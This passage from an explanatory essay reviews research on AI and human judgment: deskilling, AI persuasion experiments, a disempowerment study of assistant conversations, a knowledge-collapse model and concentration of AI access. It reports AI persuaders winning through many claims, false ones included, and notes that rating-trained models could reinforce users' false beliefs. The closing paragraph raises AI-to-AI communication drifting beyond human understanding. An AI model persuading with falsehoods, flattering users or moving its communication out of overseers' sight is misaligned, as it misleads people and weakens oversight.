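The most striking evidence that relying on AI can erode an established skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from about 28% to about 22%. If AI caused the drop, a few months of using it were enough to make specialists less attentive. But neither doctors nor patients were randomly assigned, so the patients examined without AI afterwards may have differed from those before. A heavier workload could also explain some of the fall.

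A study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew more press attention, but its evidence is weaker. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions while writing, and many had trouble quoting from the essays they had just written. Only 18 people returned for the session in which some ChatGPT users had to write unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues described an accumulating "cognitive debt", but critics disputed the inference. Brains can be expected to work less hard during an easier task, and this doesn't show that the ChatGPT users couldn't work harder when needed.

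Surveys provide a little more evidence. Krook describes one in which Microsoft researchers asked 319 office workers about 936 occasions when they had used AI. The more workers trusted the AI, the less critically they reported thinking about the task. These results are self-reported, and they could reflect a sensible habit of checking only the tools one distrusts.

### An adviser that can change its user's mind

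Delegation also becomes riskier if the adviser can steer people towards conclusions someone else has chosen. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early attempt to explain why AI might become more persuasive than people, pointed out that an AI system never tires, costs little per conversation, and can draft many replies and send whichever seems most persuasive. At the time, AI's advantage over people was still mostly a forecast.

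*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position out of 100, discussed it by text with a partner who might be a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public, and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. It also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had picked the topics, prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000.

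The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still won by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, roughly 55 words every 90 seconds. At full speed it made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation, against about 12 when slowed down. Across both people and AI, the number of claims correlated closely with the amount of persuasion. So the AI's advantage seems to come less from picking the perfect line, as *Artificial Influence* had suggested, than from making more claims.

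In the final experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking with professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Giving people facts and arguments is usually the respectful way to change their minds, since they can weigh what they hear. These listeners seem to have had trouble doing that. False claims persuaded them about as well as true ones, and people whose partner had made more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect dishonesty. Thinking through an argument doesn't protect people who can't tell when the reasons they are given are bad.

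When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A single conversation leaves most people close to where they started, but nobody yet knows what happens to someone who talks to the same assistant every day. The experiment also differs from ordinary use because the researchers told the AI to persuade, and the participants had no history with it. People who have trusted an assistant for years might be influenced more, or they might know its habits well enough to discount them.

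### What people hand over in practice

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in real use by having Claude models screen and rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. They defined a person as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The models can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the ratings mostly measure the potential for these harms.

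Severe potential was rare. Its most common type, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use.

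In the conversations closest to Krook's argument, people let the AI make decisions that express who they are. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, including emojis, and for how many hours to wait before sending them. They came back for the next message as soon as they had a reply. In 0.018% of conversations, a user showed signs of having acted on the AI's words against their own values. Some regretted it immediately and told Claude that "it wasn't me". The true figure is probably higher, since most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot.

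Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talk about can't fully explain the increase. But people who leave ratings are not typical users, and the kind of person who leaves them may have changed. They may also have become more willing to confide in an AI system.

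Users rated these conversations better than average, except where they had visibly acted against their values, when ratings were well below average. Ratings were above average where users had taken on a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that trains its models to earn good ratings could therefore make the problem worse without intending to. However, the reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies much.

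Two of the four authors list Anthropic as their employer, so the company was studying its own product and using its own models to rate the conversations. Those ratings were within one severity level of human labels more than 95% of the time, and the researchers published their instructions so that others could repeat the work on other chatbots, but outsiders can't inspect the conversations. The rising trend and the flattering ratings are awkward for Anthropic, which counts in the study's favour, but the reassuring headline rate depends on how the researchers separated moderate cases from severe ones.

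This data also treats each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone's judgment got worse over months of use. No study has followed heavy users for a decade, but expert opinion is a partial substitute. In 2025 Elon University asked 301 technology experts how AI would change a list of human traits by 2035. More of them expected harm than benefit for most of the traits, including people's sense of agency and willingness to think deeply, but more expected benefit than harm for decision-making and problem-solving. The university chose whom to invite and the experts chose whether to answer, so the results only show what an interested group thinks.

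### Calculators, tutors and people without a lawyer

The oldest reply is that people have handed skills over to tools before and were better off. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a king warns that writing will make people forgetful because they will stop exercising their memories. He was partly right, since few people now learn long poems by heart. But writing also let people compare and correct arguments too long to remember. People later came to rely on calculators for arithmetic, and schools kept teaching enough of it for most people to notice an absurd answer. Sharma and colleagues accept the general point. In their view, someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but hasn't lost any power over their life.

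The comparison with calculators holds for many uses of AI, such as formatting references or recalling the syntax of a programming language. It weakens as the task gets closer to deciding what to do. A calculator carries out one step of a plan that its user made, whereas an assistant can supply the plan and the reasons for it. Giving up judgment is also more serious than giving up long division, because people rely on judgment to tell whether giving up a skill was wise and to notice what else they have lost.

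Another reply is that the harm comes from how people use AI, which designers can change. In Bastani's study, a tutor that gave hints removed the damage to test scores. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a pre-2025 experiment with 274 participants, those who got maths help written by ChatGPT showed a learning gain of 17%, against 1.85% for those with no help. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes AI mentoring for disadvantaged students that did not give answers, made them reflect on their strategy, and helped them manage their own learning. In *From tool to scaffold*, students in Saudi Arabia who were learning to write in English kept logs of their AI use and had to verify what it told them, and they reported only moderate reliance on it.

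These results make it hard to claim that AI weakens judgment regardless of how people use it. But in each case someone other than the user set the rules, and *From tool to scaffold* warns that over-reliance becomes much more likely without that structure. An adult at home can always open the version that gives the answer. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that has not been peer reviewed, as part of a growing body of evidence that students commonly use AI to skip the effort that leads to learning. The hint-giving tutor improved performance by 127% in practice but not on the test.

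Krook's argument is weakest for people who never had good advice. He pictures someone with sound judgment giving it up to a machine. But a tenant facing eviction who can't afford a lawyer, for example, has little legal judgment to lose. An assistant that explains her options can increase her autonomy in the sense Krook cares about, because it lets her act on aims she already has. Krook himself cites a study in which people preferred a chatbot's legal advice to a lawyer's, and another in which people were happier discussing embarrassing medical problems with a chatbot than with a doctor.

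How often AI advice improves people's results depends on whether they can tell good advice from bad. Shen and Tamkin mention two studies. In one, call-centre workers solved 15% more problems with AI help, and the least experienced gained most. In the other, advice from GPT-4 improved results for small business owners in Kenya who were already doing well, but worsened them for those who were struggling. Call centres have supervisors and deal with a narrow range of problems, whereas the business owners had to decide for themselves which suggestions suited their businesses.

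### Telling a harmless shift from a lasting loss

Losing a skill does little harm when failures are easy to see without it. A driver who can't read a map still notices when the satnav has taken her to the wrong place. But a patient whose doctor has missed a growth may not find out for years, and someone who has drifted into a career that fits her AI assistant's profile of her, rather than what she wants, may never realize it. Losing a skill also matters less if a few people can preserve it for everyone. A society needs only a few people who can navigate by the stars, because they can teach the rest, but nobody can preserve another person's sense of what she wants.

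The other difference is how quickly the skill returns, which almost none of the studies measured. Researchers could take AI away from long-term users for a month, then plant errors in its advice and see whether the users catch more of them than they did before the break. If the Polish endoscopists' detection rate climbs back to 28% after some months of unaided work, they were merely rusty. That result wouldn't show how well doctors would do if they had trained with AI from the start, since they would have no earlier skill to recover.

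## Could heavy use of AI shrink what a society knows?

A person who loses a skill can usually relearn it from others, but recovery is harder if people in general stop finding things out and sharing them. This can happen even if nobody has become less able. *General knowledge* is the understanding that a community shares, such as how infections spread or what a bond is, as opposed to facts about one person's case. *Knowledge collapse* is a lasting fall in general knowledge that occurs because people stop doing the learning that renews it.

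*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives the most developed argument that AI could shrink what a society knows. It is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it presents a mathematical model with no measurements.

### How learning for oneself helps everyone else

In the model, good decisions need both general knowledge and facts about the decision-maker's own case. An investor has to know what shares and bonds are and how soon she will need her money. The two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning more of one makes the other more useful. Acemoglu and colleagues go further and assume that facts about one's own case are useless without general knowledge. Their example is a doctor who can see a patient's symptoms but doesn't understand the disease.

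People often gain both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug benefits mostly by getting her own system running again. She also learns something that would help other engineers if she wrote it up. But her write-up would be a tiny part of what engineers collectively know, so it would hardly affect what she can look up herself, and she ignores it when deciding how hard to work on the bug.

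An engineer investigates a problem to fix her own system, and what she learns also helps other engineers. If agentic AI tells her how to fix it, she has less reason to investigate, and the others lose that knowledge. She is better off using the AI, given what everyone knows today, but people who come later find less to build on.

The stock of general knowledge, X, measures how precisely the community understands a world that keeps changing. From one period to the next it follows this rule:

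1/X(next) = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

Here e is each person's learning effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields. Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. Such changes, like the appearance of a new disease, make old knowledge less accurate.

Suppose Σ² is 0.1. If the stock of general knowledge, X, is 5 and nobody learns anything, X falls to 3.3 in one period. To keep X at 5, people's learning has to add 5 each period. If X is only 1, learning has to add just 0.11. A small stock therefore takes much less learning to maintain than a large one, which makes collapse less likely. But people also learn less when general knowledge is poor, because studying their own case then benefits them less, and this makes collapse more likely.

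### When the stock runs out

Which of these effects is stronger depends on the *elasticity* of effort, which is how sharply people cut back when learning benefits them less. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the answer changes at an elasticity of 4, where halving the benefit cuts effort to a sixteenth.

Suppose the stock of general knowledge is already very low and then falls to a hundredth of its level. The learning needed to maintain it shrinks with the square of the stock, so it falls to about a ten-thousandth. The benefit of effort shrinks with the square root, so it falls to about a tenth. If the elasticity of effort with respect to that benefit is 4, effort also falls to about a ten-thousandth, which is just enough to maintain the remaining knowledge. If the elasticity is higher, people make too little effort to maintain even a small stock, and it dwindles to nothing.

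Below 4, any community that starts with some general knowledge settles at the same positive level. More accurate AI lowers that level but does not create a tipping point. Above 4, there can be two stable outcomes, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. A community that starts above the tipping point between them recovers from small losses, and one that starts below it slides to zero. As AI becomes more accurate, the high level falls and the tipping point rises until they meet. Beyond that accuracy, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the complete-collapse threshold, general knowledge falls to zero from any starting level.

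This explains how better AI can leave people worse off. At first, more accurate advice helps decisions more than the loss of general knowledge hurts them. But further gains in accuracy help less once the advice is already good, and further losses hurt more as general knowledge becomes scarce. Under a mild technical condition, welfare rises up to some level of accuracy and falls after that. It eventually reaches zero even when the elasticity is below 4 and there is no tipping point.

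In the model, better pooling of what people learn always helps, but with strongly diminishing returns. For large communities, each tenfold increase in pooling raises the collapse threshold by about the same amount. The model's formulas also imply that in a large, collapse-prone community, the best level of AI accuracy is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse, so a policy that limited AI's accuracy would have little room for error.

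The assumption that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge is more doubtful than the algebra. A patient can benefit from taking the right pill without knowing any pathology, and today's AI models already contain a lot of general knowledge that they can apply for her. This weakens the argument in the short run, but the world changes, and somebody or something still has to discover a new disease before an AI model can give good advice about it.

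### A toy case

An equation much simpler than the model of Acemoglu and colleagues can illustrate how a tipping point behaves. Suppose that if general knowledge is G one year, it is mG²/(G² + 0.04) the next. Here m stands for how much people still learn and share, and it falls as AI improves. G stops changing when the formula returns the value put into it.

| m | Stable level of G | Tipping point |
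|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Below 0.4 | 0 only | None |

As m falls towards 0.4, G shrinks gradually, but once m is below 0.4, G collapses. Suppose that m is 0.41 and G has settled at 0.25, when another improvement in AI lowers m to 0.39. G falls slowly at first, to about 0.18 after 10 years, and then faster, to 0.02 by year 22. The damage also becomes harder to undo over time. Keeping m above 0.4 would have prevented the collapse, but by year 20 m would have to rise above 0.6 for G to recover.

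The equation assumes that collapse is possible, because zero is a stable state for every value of m. It therefore can't show that real societies have a tipping point, but it does show that a slow decline would be poor evidence against one.

### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The best evidence that AI reduces public sharing comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared its activity with that of similar sites which ChatGPT should have affected less, and estimated that posts fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. An early version, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), estimated a fall of 15.6% by comparing Stack Overflow with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts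 and two mathematics sites.

The decline has since become much steeper. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied more than 2 million questions about 30 programming languages. By November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, new questions were about 80% below the level projected from the earlier trend. This figure is a weaker measure of AI's effect than the earlier ones because it extends a two-year trend for three more years and uses no comparison sites to rule out other causes.

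Han and colleagues also had an AI model sort 54,600 questions about Python, the most common language on the site, by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Advanced questions probably still became rarer, though by much less than basic ones. If Python questions fell by the same 80%, then for every 100 that the old trend would have produced, there were only 20, about 11 of them advanced and one basic. At the old shares, those 100 would have included 15 advanced questions and 33 basic ones. The sorting is rough, since four trained people all agreed on only 124 of the 324 questions they rated.

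Losing the easy questions may not reduce general knowledge much. Han and colleagues found that the loss was concentrated in subjects the site had already covered heavily, where one more question about loops in Python adds almost nothing. Meanwhile, the share of questions about using OpenAI's models in software grew almost nineteenfold, so people still ask in public about some new things. The larger loss could come later, because beginners have traditionally entered technical fields through easy problems, and some of them would have gone on to answer hard ones.

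Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis instead of in public posts. A count of public posts can't distinguish that from a real fall in learning. But people outside a company still can't use the lessons recorded on its private wiki.

The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), which Acemoglu and Ozdaglar co-wrote, found that after ChatGPT's release, articles that resembled its output got fewer views than articles that didn't. The similar articles may also have received fewer edits, but the paper calls that result inconclusive. When Acemoglu and colleagues cite the paper to support their model, they are less cautious and describe a decline in both reading and writing on Wikipedia.

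If fewer people read a site such as Wikipedia, fewer may eventually write for it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were down roughly 8% on the year before, a figure Pew Research Center quotes. The Foundation blamed AI and AI search summaries and, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, fears that the number of volunteers and donors will fall too.

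AI has not visibly reduced the work of the Wikipedia volunteers who discuss articles and set policy. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 25 years of English Wikipedia. Edits to policy pages dropped 22% relative to article edits when ChatGPT came out, but the study found no lasting change in the trend. Because it used article edits as the baseline, it can't show whether AI reduced those. Editing had peaked around 2007, so simply comparing activity before and after ChatGPT would mistake a decline that began long before for an effect of AI.

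### Would people really stop learning?

Nobody has measured the elasticity that decides whether the model has a tipping point, which Kallel and El Louadi consider the model's central weakness. The threshold of 4 is high. Economists usually find elasticities below 1 when they study how individual workers adjust their hours to temporary changes in pay. Learning may respond more sharply than working hours, but researchers would have to show that it does.

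In an extension of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues let the public by-product shrink faster than effort does, which makes the condition for collapse easier to meet. If halving effort cuts the by-product to a quarter, an elasticity above 2 is enough for collapse. Such a steep drop seems plausible for programmers, since a busy programmer probably stops writing up solutions for strangers before cutting anything else.

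The elasticity also surely differs between fields. Kallel and El Louadi expect doctors, lawyers and engineers to keep learning because of licences, legal liability and reputation, and Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory medical training ensures a minimum level of learning. So collapse is more likely in subjects that people study only to solve an immediate problem. Stack Overflow's users may be unusually likely to learn this way, which would make the site a poor guide to medicine.

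Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring how people respond to AI assistants by comparing teams or firms that get them at different times. Researchers would count public contributions, such as documentation and shared explanations, and distinguish people who contribute less from people who stop contributing. Such a study would capture only the first few years of a change that might take decades. It might also find that people use the time they save to work on harder problems and share the results, and if they do so consistently, the argument for collapse fails.

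Another objection is that the model leaves out people whose job or purpose is to preserve knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who argued that women past childbearing age drove the evolution of long human lives by helping to provide for children. Robbins thinks older experts play a similar role in preserving knowledge. They teach and correct others out of concern for their successors or their reputations, so better personal advice from AI doesn't remove their motive. If they add even a little general knowledge every period, the total can no longer settle at zero. Much the same could be said of universities and public laboratories, which pay people to produce general knowledge.

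This is a good reason to doubt a fall to zero, but a small steady contribution maintains only a small stock of knowledge. Today's older experts learned as beginners by working through problems. If beginners stop doing that, the supply of experts will stay steady for a generation and then shrink, so Robbins's grandmothers would delay the decline but not stop it.

The little evidence on experienced contributors is mixed. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research in which newer users accounted for most of the site's decline, while experienced ones stayed active. But Kim, Vitale and colleagues found in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) that people who had mostly answered questions posted fewer answers in the year after ChatGPT's release. This may be because they had fewer questions to answer. People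 who had mostly asked questions began answering more. Their answers were worded more like ChatGPT's, and the people who had posted the questions accepted a smaller share of them than before.

### Can AI add to the stock itself?

The basic model assumes that only people create general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this its most vulnerable assumption, and cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Biologists everywhere can use its predictions, so they are general knowledge in the ordinary sense. AI could also help people share what they learn, for example by turning a doctor's notes on a difficult case into a publishable report. Each hour of human effort would then add more to general knowledge, which might make up for people putting in fewer hours.

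In one extension, Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI that produces *synthetic data*, meaning new information about the world that does not depend on human learning. They add a fixed amount of it to the stock of general knowledge each period, so the stock never falls to zero. In the earlier numerical example, AI that added 0.11 each period would keep the stock at 1 even if people learned nothing. Keeping it at 5 would require adding 5 each period, about 45 times as much, so preventing total collapse takes far less synthetic data than replacing what people contribute now.

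In this version, more accurate personal advice still lowers general knowledge, but that result assumes the amount of synthetic data stays constant as the advice improves. In reality, the same advances could both improve the advice and increase the synthetic data. Which would grow faster is an empirical question that the extension leaves open.

Mathematics is the clearest test, because a program called a proof assistant can check a formal proof line by line. In 2022 a DeepMind system found ways to multiply certain tables of numbers in fewer steps than any published method. In 2025 its successor found a shorter method for a common case where the best general technique dated from 1969. AI systems now prove new theorems too. So the claim that new general knowledge must come from human effort is false in mathematics, at least when it comes to who does the proving.

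I think the objection that a proof no person has read adds nothing to human understanding is only partly right, and mathematicians seem to agree. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, checking more cases than anyone could by hand. Many colleagues found the proof unsatisfying because it gave little insight, but they use the theorem anyway. An engineer can likewise rely on a result without following the proof. But she can't learn from a list of true statements which ones matter, and so far people have supplied most of that judgment.

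Mathematics is also the case most favourable to AI. Proofs take little work to check and a proven theorem stays true, so the term for a changing world, Σ², is close to zero. In medicine, finding out whether a treatment works can take years of trials on patients, and a treatment that works can stop working when bacteria become resistant. Even AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Acemoglu and colleagues also distinguish fields where a machine can check its own answers from those where it can't. Success with theorems is therefore weak evidence that AI could maintain a society's knowledge of disease, schooling or law without people's help.

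Programming falls between the two, since a computer can run code but can't always tell whether it does what the user wanted. Kallel and El Louadi argue that if public knowledge decays, AI's advice should eventually get worse, because AI models learn from that knowledge. So far, coding assistants have improved while users left Stack Overflow. This is evidence against a rapid decline in AI's advice, but not against the mathematical model of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which the advice stays equally accurate but can become useless for lack of general knowledge.

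Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model includes the knowledge people lose but leaves out new kinds they gain. AI might replace memorised facts and routine procedures while people get better at framing problems and judging a machine's work. These gains are uncertain, though, given the evidence that people who hand over a whole task learn less about how to check it.

### One source or many

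General knowledge can also narrow even if the amount of it doesn't shrink. Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* models people who choose between learning from the full range of sources and using cheaper AI that favours the most common views. When AI made learning 20% cheaper in the main simulation, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than without the discount. Doctors in such a world might know common diseases as well as ever but forget the rare ones. The effect is weaker if people can see that unusual knowledge is valuable and will pay extra to find it.

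Narrowing matters more if everyone relies on the same AI. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI system to a standard model in which people repeatedly average their own beliefs with those of people they listen to. The AI trains on everyone's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. In this model, some ways of weighting the training data reliably improve learning across a wide range of conditions, but only if the AI updates slowly enough.

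They also compare one global system with several local ones, each trained on a particular community or subject. The local systems improved learning in every setting they considered, and replacing them with one global system made people's beliefs about at least one subject less accurate. Farmers in a dry region, for instance, might learn more from a system trained on their neighbours' experience than from one that blends it with advice from rainy places.

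This is consistent with the knowledge-collapse model, in which pooling more people's learning is always good, because that model assumes that people contribute fresh observations of the world and that nothing distorts them on the way. A system that trains on people's beliefs also takes in opinions that its own earlier answers helped to form, and it may count them as new evidence. A public forum where people report what they tried and what happened therefore protects general knowledge better than an assistant with the same number of users.

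## Could knowledge about AI, and from AI, stay with a few?

A society's knowledge can keep growing while most of its members have no share in it. This could happen if only a few people are allowed to use the strongest AI systems, if only a few understand how the systems work, or if a few keep the systems' findings to themselves. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a company might keep its best model for its own use and have little idea why it works, but still publish all of its findings.

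### Who may use the strongest models

The people who build a model use it before anyone else. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company tried an internal model on ten research-level problems for *First Proof*, a mathematics challenge held in February 2026. Outsiders could read the attempted proofs, but they couldn't try the model on other problems.

Some models stay closed to the public for longer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to chosen partners, through Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said it restricted access to give the software industry time to prepare.

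Less than three months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the model's safeguards stop ordinary users from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. So the public soon got most of the model's capabilities, but not the most dangerous ones.

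OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes the model as "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. In one test, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI planned to offer Astra widely but to give its advanced cyber features first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders. In November, a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, also went first to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

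The safety reasons have some basis. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also regards sales of cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. A company that both sells a capability and decides who is fit to buy it has a conflict of interest, even if its caution is sincere.

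Governments can also refuse access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* logs changes in access, including a period when Mythos 5 was unavailable to its customers. Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government approved. As Lewis argued about the aeroplane, customers can use a machine's power only while someone else allows it.

### Who owns the computers

Building a rival model takes a great many specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%. That last figure excludes smuggled chips and computers that Chinese firms rent abroad,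 though Epoch doubts that smuggled chips come close to making up the difference.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power, and that Google's AI laboratory can't use much of what Google owns because the company rents it out or needs it elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's supply at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million, a quarter of the world total, which implies that the total is roughly 20 million and OpenAI's share is less than a tenth.

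So no single laboratory has close to a majority of the world's computing power. The owners of this computing power are still in a strong position, because a new laboratory would probably have to rent from one of a handful of companies, several of which build competing models.

### How fast everyone else catches up

*Open-weight models* do the most to keep access to AI from being concentrated. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run them, and nobody can take them back. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, a gap in ability about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

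The lag is longer for cyber skills, where access matters most. Epoch put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in earlier tests. CAISI, its US counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

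These figures may understate how far open models lag behind. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is right, a gap of four months is closer to eight months. One weakness of the comparison is that some private testers may have run the open models through hosting services that made them perform worse.

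Measured lags also leave out the time a developer spends using a model before outsiders can test it. If a company uses a model privately for three months, and an open-weight equivalent appears four months after release, the company's staff have had a seven-month lead. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no score.

A shopkeeper can write to suppliers just as well with last winter's best model, but someone attacking or defending a bank may be at a great disadvantage with it. A lead also matters more when progress is faster. If models improve twice as fast, a four-month lead means twice the difference in ability. Rivals soon match each model, but its developer may have a better one by then, so the leaders' narrow advantage could last as long as they stay ahead.

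The short lag may not last. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch's data come mostly from a few Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them. They would have a commercial reason to do so if they ever took the lead.

For ordinary purposes, though, access to AI has spread very fast. ChatGPT's weekly users have grown from more than 700 million in mid-2025 to about 1.2 billion, so AI as a whole is hardly limited to an elite. The serious worry about access concerns the newest models and a few dangerous skills.

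### Who gains most from AI help

Two people can use the same model and benefit very differently. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the call-centre study that Shen and Tamkin cite, followed 5,172 customer-support agents. Their company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Productivity rose by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

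The assistant had learned from records of past conversations, including what the company's most successful agents tended to say, and it suggested similar replies to beginners. After two months on the job, agents with the assistant did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The assistant spread knowledge that a few agents had built up through practice to the other agents. The study uses data from 2020 and 2021, so the assistant was far weaker than today's.

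*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse among programmers. The researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the public work of about 160,000 developers. They estimated that using AI raised output by 3.6%, and that experienced developers got all of the gain, although beginners used AI more. The study measured output by counting contributions, which is crude, and it did not assign AI tools at random. But the sample is large, and the result fits the finding from Kenya that AI advice helped strong small businesses and hurt weak ones.

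Readers may still see a third study quoted, but it deserves no weight. Toner-Rodgers reported in 2024 that AI helped the best materials scientists far more than the rest. In 2025 his university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said it had no confidence in the data.

The results for the call centre and the programmers probably differ because the work differs. Most customers' problems have come up before, and somebody in the company has solved them, so a beginner can do well by copying the AI's suggestion. A programmer has to decide what to build and notice when plausible code is wrong. If that explanation holds, AI will narrow gaps between workers on routine tasks and widen them on tasks that depend on judgment, even if everyone has free access to AI.

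### Does anyone understand the systems?

Knowledge of how to build AI systems, which is different from knowing why they give a particular answer, has moved into companies. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70% of people completing AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Some mathematicians are now also leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and specialist start-ups, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

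Researchers leave universities for companies partly for the salaries and partly for the chips. A professor without thousands of chips can't run the experiments that show how large models behave during training. A researcher who joins a company may have to keep secret the methods she could have published and taught at a university. Open-weight models offset some of this loss, because outsiders can examine the inner workings of a model. But the published parameters don't show how the developer chose the training data or which approaches it tried without success.

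Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, of the Swiss university EPFL, made a more alarming argument in a 2026 editorial in *Science*. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, they think the greatest danger is that people understand AI less and less, rather than its growing power. AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems in ways people can hardly follow. Many also interact with one another, and their communication could drift away from human language and thought.

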